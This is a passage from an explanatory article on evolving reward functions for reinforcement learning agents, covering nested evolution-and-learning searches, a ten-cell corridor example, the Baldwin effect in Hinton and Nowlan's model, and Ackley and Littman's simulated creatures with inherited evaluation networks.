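# Evolutionary search over reward functions for learning agents

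## What does it mean to evolve a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a simulated animal, learns by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in some state, which is the situation as its sensors register it. It takes an action, the state changes, and it receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that produces the numbers. A person usually writes it, and *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this tends to take laborious trial and error.

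Evolving a reward function means using an evolutionary algorithm to design it. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate reward functions, trains agents on them, and retains the candidates whose agents do well on a separate measure, called fitness. Fitness might be the number of meals eaten, offspring left or tasks completed, and the agent doesn't need to observe it.

Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard cycle, in which an evolutionary algorithm evaluates every member of a population, selects the better ones, alters them, and evaluates again. The alterations are mostly crossover and mutation. Crossover joins parts of two parents, so that cutting ABCDEFG and abcdefg after the third letter and swapping the tails gives ABCdefg and abcDEFG. Mutation changes occasional letters at random. When the candidates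 are reward functions, the "letters" may be reward values in a short list, the weights of a neural network that scores the agent's situation (an evaluation network), or the parts of a small program, in which case the method is genetic programming.

### The two loops

A reward function has no fitness of its own. The only way to judge one is to let an agent learn from it and see how the agent fares, so one search has to run inside another:

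1. Draw a starting population of reward functions.
2. For each one, create a fresh learner, put it in an environment and let it learn for a lifetime, during which its reward function stays fixed.
3. Measure the fitness of that lifetime. Repeat with new learners and average the results, since a single lifetime may be lucky.
4. Select the reward functions with the highest averages.
5. Vary them by mutation and crossover to make the next generation.
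6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the computing budget runs out or fitness stops rising.

The inner loop is learning within a lifetime, and the outer loop is variation and selection across lifetimes. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) compare this to nature, where evolution slowly changes what animals find rewarding and learning quickly changes how they pursue it.

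Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put the aim of the whole procedure in one line, which in slightly adapted notation reads:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, e \rangle} \, [F(h)]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions $r$, and $P$ is a probability distribution over environments, from which an environment $e$ is drawn. $A(r)$ is the agent $A$ learning under reward $r$, the angle brackets stand for its interaction with $e$, and $h$ is the resulting history, everything the agent sensed and did in that lifetime. $F$ maps a history to a fitness number. The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs take averages, over chance events within a lifetime and over environments. The $\arg\max$ selects $r^*$, the reward function that gives the learning agent the highest expected fitness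 across environments.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses a compact version of the same objective, $\arg\max F(\mathcal{L}(\cdot\,; r))$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the learning algorithm. Chang and colleagues apply a two-level version to simulated robots. They use the task score only to choose between reward functions, and the learner neither observes nor optimises it.

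In some simulated worlds, nobody computes $F$. Fitness is endogenous, meaning that agents pass on their reward functions only if they survive and reproduce. The formula also assumes that the best reward function stays fixed. When many agents learn and evolve together, each agent's environment includes all the others, and Abrantes and colleagues point out that the best reward then keeps shifting, with no clear point at which evolution would settle.

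### A corridor with ten cells

A simple example is a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with a wall behind cell 0 and food in cell 9. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step forward or back, except in cell 0, where it can only step forward. When it reaches cell 9, it eats and immediately returns to cell 0. Its lifetime lasts 100 steps, and its fitness is the number of meals it eats. A perfect agent needs nine steps per meal, so it eats eleven times.

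The learner uses a standard method, Q-learning. For each state $s$ and action $a$ it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward to come, and after every step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

In this rule, $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $a'$ ranges over the actions available in that state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. All estimates begin at zero. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate and picks at random when they tie, so it acts at random until it receives some reward.

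A random walker is slow to reach the food, and the lecture notes *Markov Chains 2* (2020) give a short proof. The walker either advances at once or falls back and has to recover the lost ground, so each new cell takes two more steps to reach, on average, than the one before. The first move forward takes 1 step, the next takes 3, then 5, up to 17 for the move from cell 8 to cell 9, so even a walker right beside the food needs 17 more steps on average. The nine odd numbers add up to 81, the square of nine. *Random Walks, Hitting Times and Application to 2-SAT* (Sauerwald, 2023) shows more generally that the walk from cell $k$ to cell $n$ takes $n^2 - k^2$ steps on average.

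Now give this learner three different rewards.

In the first case, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each meal and nothing else, so reward and fitness coincide. It takes 81 steps on average to reach the first meal, and in more than a quarter of lifetimes it never eats. An agent that does eat learns little from its first meal, because the update credits only the last move, from cell 8 into cell 9. On the second trip, the agent wanders again until it reaches cell 8, which takes 64 steps on average, and then needs one more step. Two meals therefore take 146 steps on average, but a lifetime lasts only 100, and the agent averages about one meal per lifetime.

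Suppose instead that the agent receives 1 for each step towards the food and loses 1 for each step away. This is a shaping reward, an extra payment for intermediate steps that speeds up learning. Information now arrives at every step. In each of cells 1 to 8 the agent makes at most one wrong move, which costs it two steps, so the first meal comes by step 25 at the latest and around step 17 on average. After that it walks straight. It usually ends up with ten meals. (The deduction is needed. Without it, a learner that once stepped back would find that stepping back leads to a place where stepping forward pays, and could get stuck going to and fro.)

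The last candidate gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in cell 8, beside the food. Although this rewards agents for approaching the food, it teaches them to stay near it without eating. An agent that walks to cell 8 and then shuttles between cells 7 and 8 collects 47 units of reward in a lifetime, while one that eats goes back to the start each time and collects 11. Some agents step onto the food by accident before they learn to shuttle, which brings the average to about half a meal, but agents that have learned to maximize their reward don't eat.

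Selection keeps the progress reward because it led to about ten meals, while the other two rewards led to about one meal and half a meal. The 47 units of reward that the hovering agent collected do not affect the choice. Singh and colleagues found something similar in a simulated foraging task, where some rewards made the agent open food boxes at the expense of eating from them.

The ranking depends on the lifetime as well as on the corridor. Over 1,000 steps, the learner rewarded only for meals learns the route backward from the food, one cell per trip, and eats about 84 meals. The learner given the progress reward eats about 110. The gap has shrunk from tenfold to about a third because a longer lifetime gives the agent time to learn even from a less helpful reward. The hovering agent still averages only about one meal, which it gets by accident.

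A candidate in this example could be a list of three numbers that set the rewards for a meal, a step of progress and standing beside the food. The reward functions above are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Crossover could take the first number from the first list and the rest from the second, giving (1, 1, 0), which rewards both meals and progress and does as well as rewarding progress alone. Mutation might turn (0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 2) or (0, 1, 3). An agent that maximises its lifetime reward still eats under (0, 1, 2), but under (0, 1, 3) it hovers beside the food without eating. The behaviour switches when the reward for standing beside the food exceeds about 2.6 times the reward for progress, so a small change in one number can take fitness from near its maximum to zero.

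### What else evolution can change

An evolutionary algorithm can vary four parts of a learning agent, one of which is the reward. Research on the other three often goes by similar names.

The most direct thing to evolve is the policy. In the simplest scheme that Moriarty and colleagues describe, each candidate is a list with one preferred action per state, and the agent doesn't learn during its lifetime. The corridor needs only ten entries, and "always forward" would get all eleven meals, which is a strong argument against evolving rewards for a single unchanging corridor. Suppose instead that the food is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent starts at the opposite end. An inherited policy of always walking right then gets eleven meals in half of its lifetimes and none in the other half, while a learner rewarded for progress gets about ten in either case. Singh and colleagues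 expect that, in general, the reward will capture what environments have in common and learning will capture what is peculiar to the current one. Evolving policies directly also wastes information. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, observe that evolutionary algorithms typically judge a policy by its total score over whole episodes and make little use of individual states, actions and rewards, which is one reason they need so much experience.

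Evolution can also vary the learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into a changed policy. This changes how the agent learns rather than what it learns to get, which the reward function determines. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) uses the same pair of loops. The inner loop trains an agent under a candidate loss function, the quantity that learning is meant to reduce, and the outer loop searches for loss functions that train agents well. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies mutation and crossover to whole update rules, and favours parents that differ from each other so that crossover does not just recombine near copies.

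A third line of work evolves a neural network's initial weights and leaves the reward and the learning rule unchanged. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter in a textbook on evolving neural networks, describes simulated running robots whose evolved initial weights let them adjust to a new target speed within 30 simulated seconds. The experimenter specifies the robots' reward.

Early systems rarely isolate the reward. In the evolutionary reinforcement learning algorithm of 1991, as Abrantes and colleagues summarise it, evolution set the starting weights of two networks. An action network chose what to do and changed through learning during the agent's life, while an evaluation network supplied the reward and stayed fixed from birth. When agents in such a system do well, their success may come from a good reward or from good inborn behaviour. One can also replace the other over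 the generations, because learning can steer evolution even though agents don't inherit what their parents learned (the Baldwin effect).

### What the search costs

Because the loops are nested, their sizes multiply. A modest search with 50 reward functions, 100 generations and 10 lifetimes for each reward function takes 50 × 100 × 10 = 50,000 training runs. In the corridor, that is five million steps, which a computer can simulate quickly. If each run takes an hour, as training a simulated robot easily can, the search takes 50,000 hours, or nearly six years on one machine. The generations have to run one after another, but the 500 runs within each generation are independent, so 500 machines could finish the search in 100 hours.

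Published searches have made different compromises. Instead of using evolution, Singh and colleagues searched a near-exhaustive grid of 54,000 reward functions and averaged results over 200 sampled environments. This was feasible because the environments were tiny. Chang and colleagues, working with physics simulations, tried only 16 candidates per round and relied on a language model to make each one worth testing.

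An evolutionary search can reduce training by letting learners inherit what their predecessors learned. This is called Lamarckian search, as opposed to Darwinian search, in which every generation's learners start from scratch. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023) call the Darwinian approach inefficient because it discards knowledge that earlier generations acquired. But starting from scratch makes it easier to judge rewards. If a learner inherits a trained policy, its fitness reflects its ancestors' rewards as well as its own, so a bad reward can look good for a while because of the inherited skill.

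Another way is to predict fitness instead of measuring it. *Optimization of Neural Network Designs*, from the same textbook, explains how a statistical model fitted to completed runs can replace most of the remaining runs. The benefit depends on the model. In a helicopter-hovering task where the outer loop tuned eight settings of the inner search, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) improved the results, while a simple quadratic model made them worse than using no model.

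## How can learning during life change what evolution finds?

When a search tests each genome only after its agent has learned, learning affects which genomes survive, even if offspring inherit nothing their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896) that this happens in nature. Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn independently proposed the same idea that year, and biologists have called it the Baldwin effect since 1953.

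Baldwin wanted to explain instincts that depend on several coordinated parts. Part of such an instinct may be useless on its own, so it is hard to see how natural selection could build the whole gradually. Baldwin argued that an animal born with part of the coordination can learn the rest, so it survives and passes on the part it was born with. Its descendants vary, a few are born with slightly more of the behaviour, and over many generations the whole behaviour can become inborn. He therefore saw no need for the view, held by followers of the French naturalist Lamarck, that animals pass on habits they acquire by practice.

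His example was grasping, in creatures that hold things with the thumb and fingers on the same side until some of them discover how to press the thumb against the fingers. If the new grip is so useful that the young who fail to use it die, the survivors are the ones whose inborn abilities let them learn it. An instinct for the grip can then take any length of time to appear, because learning keeps the species alive in the meantime. A parent's practice affects whether it lives to have young, but not what they inherit.

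Learning is thought to change evolution in two stages, together known as the Baldwin effect. First, learning keeps partly adapted individuals alive, which favours the ability to learn. Later, because learning also has disadvantages, selection favours individuals who need less of it, and the learned trait becomes inborn. This second stage, called genetic assimilation, requires an environment in which the best thing to learn stays the same. Peter Turney objects in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that the name wrongly suggests a single effect.

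### Hinton and Nowlan's model

Ninety years after Baldwin made his argument in words, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) turned it into a simple simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. They imagined an organism with a neural network of 20 possible connections. Only one arrangement helps the organism reproduce. Every other arrangement is equally useless, even one with 19 of the 20 connections right.

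Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms, or alleles. A 1 sets the connection correctly, a 0 sets it wrongly, and a ? leaves a switch for the organism to set during its life. Learning consists of random guessing. The organism tries a random setting of all its switches, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits on the right arrangement. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gives the fitness formula, which for these numbers is

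$$F = 1 + 19 \times \frac{1000 - g}{1000}$$

where $g$ is the number of guesses the organism needed. One that succeeds halfway through its life has a fitness of 10.5, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. An organism born with all twenty connections right needs no guesses and has a fitness of 20.

The population has 1,000 organisms. Half of the starting genes are ?s, a quarter are 1s and a quarter are 0s. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. Offspring come from crossover without mutation, and they inherit the ?s, not the settings their parents found for them.

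Without learning, one genome in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, would be right if coin flips decided every connection. But only a quarter of the genes start as 1s, so a perfect genome is rarer, at one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

An organism that can learn needs only a genome with no 0s. Each gene avoids being a 0 with probability 3/4, and 0.75²⁰ is about 0.0032, so one starting genome in 315 could in principle learn the answer. Most of these still fail, because a genome without 0s has about thirteen ?s on average, and thirteen switches have 8,192 possible settings. Averaging over the possible numbers of ?s, about 18% of them succeed within 1,000 guesses. That comes to one starting genome in about 1,800, nearly 600 times as many as coin flips would get right. (Belew's own estimate is higher, at two successes per thousand genomes, because it treats every genome as having ten ?s.)

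A population of 1,000 therefore often begins without a single successful learner, but mating reshuffles the genes and soon produces one. At first this changes little. As Belew explains, the successful learner has many offspring, but nearly all its mates carry 0s, and so do most of the offspring. Once two successful learners mate, all their offspring can learn the answer, because neither parent has a 0 to pass on. Their descendants then take over within a few generations.

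Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the 0s disappear after about 20 generations, leaving about 55% 1s and 45% ?s. Turney reports in *How to Shift Bias* that the average fitness after 50 generations is about 11.6, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning. Hinton and Nowlan say that evolution without learning never solved the problem.

### How learning smooths the landscape

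Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each genome is a point and its fitness is the height of the ground there. Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's landscape is flat except for one spike. A genome one step from the spike is no fitter than one twenty steps away, so selection can't favor the closer one.

Learning raises the fitness of genomes near the spike, so fitness climbs gradually toward it. The table applies the fitness formula to genomes with different numbers of ?s and 1s everywhere else. Organisms that never succeed are counted as making 1,000 guesses.

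| Number of ?s | Average guesses used | Average fitness with learning | Fitness without learning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 19.8 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 18.8 | 1 |
| 9 | 440 | 11.6 | 1 |
| 12 | 887 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 15 | 985 | 1.3 | 1 |

On average, an organism with nine ?s finds the answer sooner than one with twelve and leaves nearly four times as many offspring. Selection can therefore favour a genome with more correct genes long before any genome is perfect. The learner discovers only whether the whole arrangement works, not which connections are right, but differences in how early learners succeed are enough to produce the slope in fitness.

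### When learning hides the genes

Many ?s survive because selection against the last few is weak. Replacing the last three with 1s raises fitness by less than 1%, since an organism with three ?s finds the right setting in about eight guesses. Belew calculated that an organism with five ?s can expect only about 3% more offspring in a population where every other organism has six. In his runs, ?s still made up about 30% of the genes after 500 generations.

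Learning can make organisms with different genes behave alike, and selection can't favour one over another if they do equally well. Researchers call this the hiding effect. Baldwin, borrowing a phrase from Lloyd Morgan, wrote that intelligence "prevents the 'incidence of natural selection'", and he saw this as an advantage because it gives the species time. But it also removes the pressure to turn a learned behaviour into an instinct. The same effect occurs with rewards in the corridor example, where a longer lifetime narrowed the gap between the progress reward and the less helpful one.

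Assimilation therefore depends on learning having disadvantages. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Learning and Evolution*, summarise those that Giles Mayley identified in 1997. A learner performs badly until it has learned, so it loses fitness that an animal with the right instinct would have gained. It may never meet the experience it needs, or it may learn the wrong thing. It can also spend energy on learning and injure itself while it is still incompetent. For Hinton and Nowlan's organisms, the delay is the only one of these disadvantages, and they can't learn anything false.

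In Mayley's simulations, assimilation increased with the cost of learning, although in some conditions the costs of learning outweighed its benefits. Assimilation also increased with the correlation between genetic and behavioural change, meaning the degree to which similar genomes produce similar behaviour. This correlation is perfect in Hinton and Nowlan's model, because each gene controls one connection and changing a single gene can have the same effect as learning a switch setting. When genes affect behaviour less directly, there may be no small genetic change that matches a small learned adjustment, and evolution has more difficulty making that adjustment inborn.

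The amount of learning also affects how quickly evolution makes progress. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Ron Keesing and David Stork point out that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms search at random and don't really learn. In their own experiments, they evolved the starting weights of networks that recognised digits. Evolution slowed down with too little training, because the fitness landscape stayed rough, and also with too much, because almost any starting weights did well. It sped up when they randomly varied the amount of training each network got, because some networks then always had too little time to make up for poor starting weights.

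Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, found the same pattern in Hinton and Nowlan's own model. They argue that the 1987 simulation showed only that selection favours learning, because ?s remained when it ended. They say the full Baldwin effect requires every organism to carry the perfect genome. They ran the model until all the genomes were identical, and the perfect genome took over in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. In the other runs, a 0 or a ? took over at one or more positions, and without mutation the correct allele could never come back.

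The chance of assimilation was highest when organisms had about 256 (2⁸) guesses, and it fell when they had more. Selection within the population nevertheless favours a higher limit, because the formula gives an organism that succeeds on its hundredth guess a higher fitness if its limit is 1,000 than if it is 256. *Evolutionary Le Chatelier's Principle* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a general mathematical theory, in which assimilation effectively stalls if adjustment during life works perfectly and carries no penalty.

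### Does learning speed evolution up?

Hinton and Nowlan claimed that organisms evolve much faster if they can learn. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, disputed this by solving the same problem without learning. They removed the learnable alleles (the ?s), started with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, and kept the population at 1,000. In 14 of 100 runs, every organism had the perfect genome within 150 generations.

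They also found that Hinton and Nowlan were wrong to think a perfect genome would die out even if it appeared. Hinton and Nowlan had reasoned that mating would break it up and leave it with fewer than one perfect offspring on average. But a perfect organism has twenty times the fitness of the others, so it is the first parent in about twenty matings. Crossover cuts the genome at one of 19 points, and if the cut falls near the end, the mate contributes only a few genes, which may well all be 1s. Averaged over the cuts, one mating in 19 produces a perfect offspring, so twenty matings produce slightly more than one. Including matings as the second parent brings the total to about two, and the perfect genome spreads quickly.

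Three years later, Fontanari and Santos returned to the original proportions, with 25% 1s, and estimated the chance of the perfect genome taking over at 16.7% with learning and about 9 in 100 million without it. They had to extrapolate the second figure from easier cases because the event was too rare to simulate.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare learning with different baselines. The 2017 comparison keeps the ?s in the genome but makes them useless, so a population without learning starts with only a quarter of its genes right. The 2014 comparison replaces the ?s with ordinary genes, so half are right from the start. That seems fairer, since a species that couldn't learn would have no use for ?s. In this fairer comparison, learning does not help assimilation. Without learning, the perfect genome takes over in 17.2% of runs, after 174 generations on average.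 With learning, it takes over about as often but needs more than ten times as many generations.

Learning does provide good behaviour in the meantime. Most organisms in the original simulation can find the answer within a few dozen generations, while more than four fifths of the non-learning populations never find it. The learners also search far more, making up to a million guesses per generation. Santos and colleagues calculate that this achieves about as much as testing 100,000 genomes per generation without learning, so ten guesses achieve about as much as one extra organism. Learning is therefore more efficient if a guess takes less than a tenth of the resources needed to produce a new organism, which is surely true for most animals.

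How learning affects evolution also depends on the shape of the fitness landscape. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes an earlier model in which flexibility during life sped up evolution on a sharp peak and slowed it down on a smooth, bell-shaped one. Hinton and Nowlan had similarly conceded that the effect is of little interest if the landscape already has good slopes.

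### Tests on larger networks

For thirty years, most of the evidence came from strings of about 20 genes. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) used neural networks that learned by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its error. The genome held the starting weights and, in some experiments, settings such as the learning rate. In one task, each network had to fit a new sine wave from ten points in five learning steps. No single curve could fit all the waves, so evolution couldn't encode the answer in the starting weights. The networks evolved to start out producing a sine wave, which learning then adjusted.

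They also compared this Baldwinian inheritance with Lamarckian inheritance of the trained weights. When a simulated cheetah had to run at a series of speeds, each slightly faster than the last, Lamarckian inheritance did better because the skill for one speed was a good starting point for the next. When the cheetah had to alternate between running forwards and backwards, the Lamarckian populations got stuck running backwards, while the Baldwinian ones learned both. That comparison used only two runs of each kind. In the Baldwinian runs, evolution favoured high learning rates, so assimilation made the cheetahs quicker learners rather than replacing learning with instinct.

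A more recent experiment separates learning ability from instinct more sharply. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, selected networks by their performance after training but passed on the weights from before training. The task was to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. Unevolved networks needed 1,597 passes through the data on average, while networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Evolution did not improve their performance before training. In a separate pole-balancing task, networks that had evolved for 2,000 generations kept the pole up for about five time steps without further training, no better than random networks. Both results fit the hiding effect, since selection acted only on trained networks, so an inborn skill that training could supply gave little advantage.

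Learning can also affect how much populations differ from one another. Resendez Prado (2026), in *Personality Requires Struggle*, evolved small networks that adjusted the choices of a chess program, ten populations with learning during each game and ten without. At first the learning populations differed less from one another than the non-learning ones did, as expected if learning hides differences, but from generation 34 they differed more. The evidence for this later divergence is weak, because it was significant in one test but not in another. Resendez Prado doesn't claim to have fully demonstrated the Baldwin effect, which would require tracking assimilation over hundreds of generations. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) cautions that letting evolution set some layers of a network and learning set the others does not by itself demonstrate the effect.

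### Who decides what counts as success?

In all these experiments, the experimenter decides what the learner should try to achieve. Hinton and Nowlan's organism stops guessing when it finds the right network, so it must be able to recognise that network. They admit in a footnote that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Belew finds it almost absurd that an organism could know when its own wiring is correct, but reasonable that it could notice when something good has happened to it.

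Nolfi and Floreano make the same criticism more generally, noting that animals in natural environments rarely get feedback on how they should change. They describe simulated agents that evolve to find food but learn to predict their next sensor readings. Each prediction can be checked against the reading that follows, so nobody has to provide the correct answers. But the experimenters still chose to have the agents learn prediction, and predicting accurately doesn't necessarily benefit an agent.

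Hinton and Nowlan built the correct standard of success into every organism from the start, so their model can't show how evolution would find one. If the organisms instead inherited their standard, through 20 more genes specifying which network to look for, evolution would have the same problem finding the standard as finding the network. Only one of the 2²⁰ possible standards is right, and an organism with any other would settle on a useless network and stop learning. An inherited standard helps only if evolution can find it more easily than the behaviour it leads to, as when an animal that likes the taste of food learns where to look for it.

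## What happened when simulated creatures first inherited their own goals?

Hinton and Nowlan gave every organism the right standard of success, but David Ackley and Michael Littman let evolution supply the standard, a method they called evolutionary reinforcement learning. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a simulated world in which each creature inherited a neural network that rated how good its situation was. The creature then learned to act in ways that raised the rating. Ackley and Littman did not tell the creatures that food was good or that predators were bad.

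Their chapter was published without code and gave few of the simulation's settings. The figures below for the simulated world therefore come from *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo reconstructed the original as closely as they could.

### Life and death on the grid

The world is a grid of 100 by 100 cells with walls around the edge and scattered inside. Plants grow at random, and the creatures eat them. Carnivores hunt the creatures and often notice them first, because a carnivore can see six cells and a creature only four. A creature that climbs a tree becomes invisible to carnivores, but it can't go anywhere until it climbs down.

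Each creature has an energy level between 0 and 100 and a health level between 0 and 1. A move uses 0.3 units of energy, so a full store lasts 333 moves. Eating a plant refills the store, and eating from a corpse adds 50 units. An injury from a carnivore or a collision with a wall reduces health by 0.1, so ten of them can kill a creature at full health. A creature dies when its energy or health reaches zero. With more than 60 units of energy it can reproduce, which uses 50 units.

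Fitness here is endogenous, so selection depends only on which creatures live long enough to reproduce, which provides very little information. In Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994), Ackley explains that he was looking for the least informative teacher possible and settled on death. A creature dies only once, and its death doesn't show which of several hundred moves was the mistake. The inherited judgement gives the creature feedback to learn from at every step.

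### Inborn judgement, learned action

A creature receives 28 inputs at each step. Twenty-four describe the nearest wall, plant, tree, carnivore, fellow creature and empty cell in each of the four directions. Each of these is 1 for something in the next cell, falls linearly to 0.5 for something four cells away, and is 0 if nothing of that kind is in sight. The other four inputs are the creature's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant 1.

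The evaluation network combines its weighted inputs into one number that represents how good the situation is. Its 28 weights stay fixed for the creature's life. Learning changes the action network, which receives the same inputs but has two outputs, and therefore 56 weights. The two outputs together select one of the four directions.

The reward is the change in the evaluation from one step to the next:

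$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the 28 inputs at step $t$, and $E$ is the evaluation network. A creature therefore receives reward when its situation improves, but none for staying in a good one. If it steps back and forth beside a plant, it loses on one step the reward it gains on the other. The corridor's progress reward works similarly, whereas the reward for standing beside the food made agents hover.

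The rule creates a problem when a creature eats, because the plant disappears from view. If the creature's evaluation network gives weight only to nearby plants, approaching a plant brings positive reward but eating it brings negative reward. To avoid this, the network must also give weight to energy. Suppose the energy input runs from 0 to 1 and a half-full creature eats the only plant in sight. The energy input rises by 0.5 and the plant input falls by 1, so the weight on energy must be more than twice the weight on plants, or the creature will learn not to eat.

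Evolution may find suitable goals more easily than suitable behaviour. To value approaching a plant in any direction, a creature needs four positive weights in its evaluation network, one for each direction. To be born approaching plants, it needs eight weights of the right sign in its action network, because each of the four inputs must push both outputs the right way. Random signs would be right one time in 16 for the evaluation network and one time in 256 for the action network. Requiring a positive weight on energy as well would lower the odds for the evaluation network only to one in 32. These odds ignore the size of the weights, but they suggest how an inherited goal could be easier to find than the behaviour it leads to, a condition that Hinton and Nowlan's problem did not meet.

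### One step of learning, with numbers

The creatures learn by complementary reinforcement back-propagation, which Ackley and Littman had tested on simpler problems in *Generalization and scaling in reinforcement learning*. Each of the action network's two outputs is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, which sets the probability that a random bit comes up 1. The two bits encode the move. The rule trains the network towards the bits it produced if the reward is positive, and towards the complementary (opposite) bits if the reward is negative.

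A simplified creature might have two inputs, a plant to the north and the constant 1. Its two outputs encode a direction, with 00 meaning north, 01 east, 10 west and 11 south. All its action weights start at zero, so both outputs are 0.5 and each direction has a 25% chance.

1. A plant stands three cells to the north, giving an input of 0.67. The creature happens to draw 00 and moves north, and the input rises to 0.83.
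2. Its evaluation network has a weight of 2 on this input and passes the result through the usual S-shaped function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The evaluation rises from 0.79 to 0.84, so the reward is +0.05.
3. The target $t$ for both outputs is now 0. The error is $(t-s)\,s\,(1-s) = (0-0.5) \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.125$.
4. Each weight changes by the learning rate times the error times its input. With a learning rate of 1, the weights on the plant input fall by 0.083 and the weights on the constant fall by 0.125.
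5. The next time a plant is three cells north, both outputs will be 0.455. The rule exaggerates differences from 0.5, here by doubling them, so each bit has a 41% chance of being 1 and a 59% chance of being 0.

The chance of going north has risen from 25% to about 35% (0.59 × 0.59). With no plant in sight, it has still risen to 32%, because the weights on the constant changed too. Most of what the creature has learned from one success is to go north, whether or not there is food there. It needs more experience, including some failures, to connect the direction with the plant.

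If the evaluation had fallen, the rule would have trained both outputs towards 1, meaning south. In their earlier tests, Ackley and Littman made the learning rate for punishment a tenth of the rate for reward, and at that rate the chance of going north would fall only to 24%. Kaelbling (1996), in *CRBP*, explains that each correction is small and tends to move the outputs towards 0.5, which keeps the creature from swinging between an action and its opposite. Punishment therefore makes behaviour more random until the creature tries something that works better.

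After each update, the creature's network also draws another move without carrying it out. Training continues until the network repeats a successful move or replaces a failed one, for up to 20 rounds in the grid world. The reconstruction uses only the sign of the reward, so a tiny improvement trains the network as strongly as a large one.

### How long the populations lasted

Ackley and Littman compared populations that had both evolution and learning with populations that had only one of the two. They also tested creatures with fixed random weights and creatures that wandered at random. They measured how long each population lasted before its last creature died. According to Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest's summary in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1994), populations with both processes lasted longest, those with learning alone came close behind, and those with evolution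 alone were a distant third.

Creatures that could learn but didn't evolve came much closer to the best result than those that inherited selected behaviour and couldn't learn. This is surprising because, without evolution, a creature's evaluation network is as random as its first actions, so it spends its life learning to pursue arbitrary goals.

A population's early extinction is also weak evidence that its members had poor goals, because selection favours individuals that outbreed their neighbours, whether or not this helps the population last. Ackley found an example when he edited the genes of well-adapted creatures so that they would exploit resources they had missed. According to *Out of Control*, the edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations.

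### What the genes recorded

Ackley and Littman looked at which genes changed over the generations to find out whether inherited goals mattered. Mutation affects all genes equally, but a harmful change tends to disappear because its carrier leaves fewer offspring. A gene that stays the same for a long time is therefore probably useful. Mitchell and Forrest report that the creatures also carried genes with no function, which were free to drift, for comparison.

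Early on, the genes that set the value of food in the evaluation network stayed nearly constant while the genes for food-related actions varied, but this pattern later reversed.

The Baldwin effect would produce this pattern. While creatures still had to learn to approach plants, a mutation that stopped them valuing plants did more harm than one that changed their starting actions. Once they were born approaching plants, selection preserved the genes for their starting actions instead. The evidence is indirect, since a gene that stays constant shows only that changing it did harm. But it separates the effect of the inherited reward from that of inherited behaviour, which survival times alone cannot do.

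Inborn behaviour can also hide bad goals, an effect that Ackley and Littman called shielding. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo define it as a well-adapted, hard-wired action network protecting a badly adapted learning network from selection. For example, a creature might be born with a strong tendency to run from carnivores and an evaluation network that rates a nearby carnivore as good. Each escape lowers the evaluation, so learning weakens the tendency to run. If the creature breeds before it loses that tendency, its offspring inherit both the good behaviour and the bad goal.

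The learning rule helps explain how a good habit could persist despite punishment. The error contains the factor $s(1-s)$, which is small when an output is near 0 or 1. If a strong inborn tendency makes an output 0.01, a punishment moves the weights only about a thirteenth as far as it would at 0.5. The learning rate for punishment is also low.

Because of shielding, a creature's goals can be an unreliable guide to what helps it survive. After a long run, a successful population may carry evaluation networks that selection stopped maintaining many generations earlier. Rewards from the period when its members still had to learn are better evidence of what the population needed to survive.

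### Rebuilding the experiment

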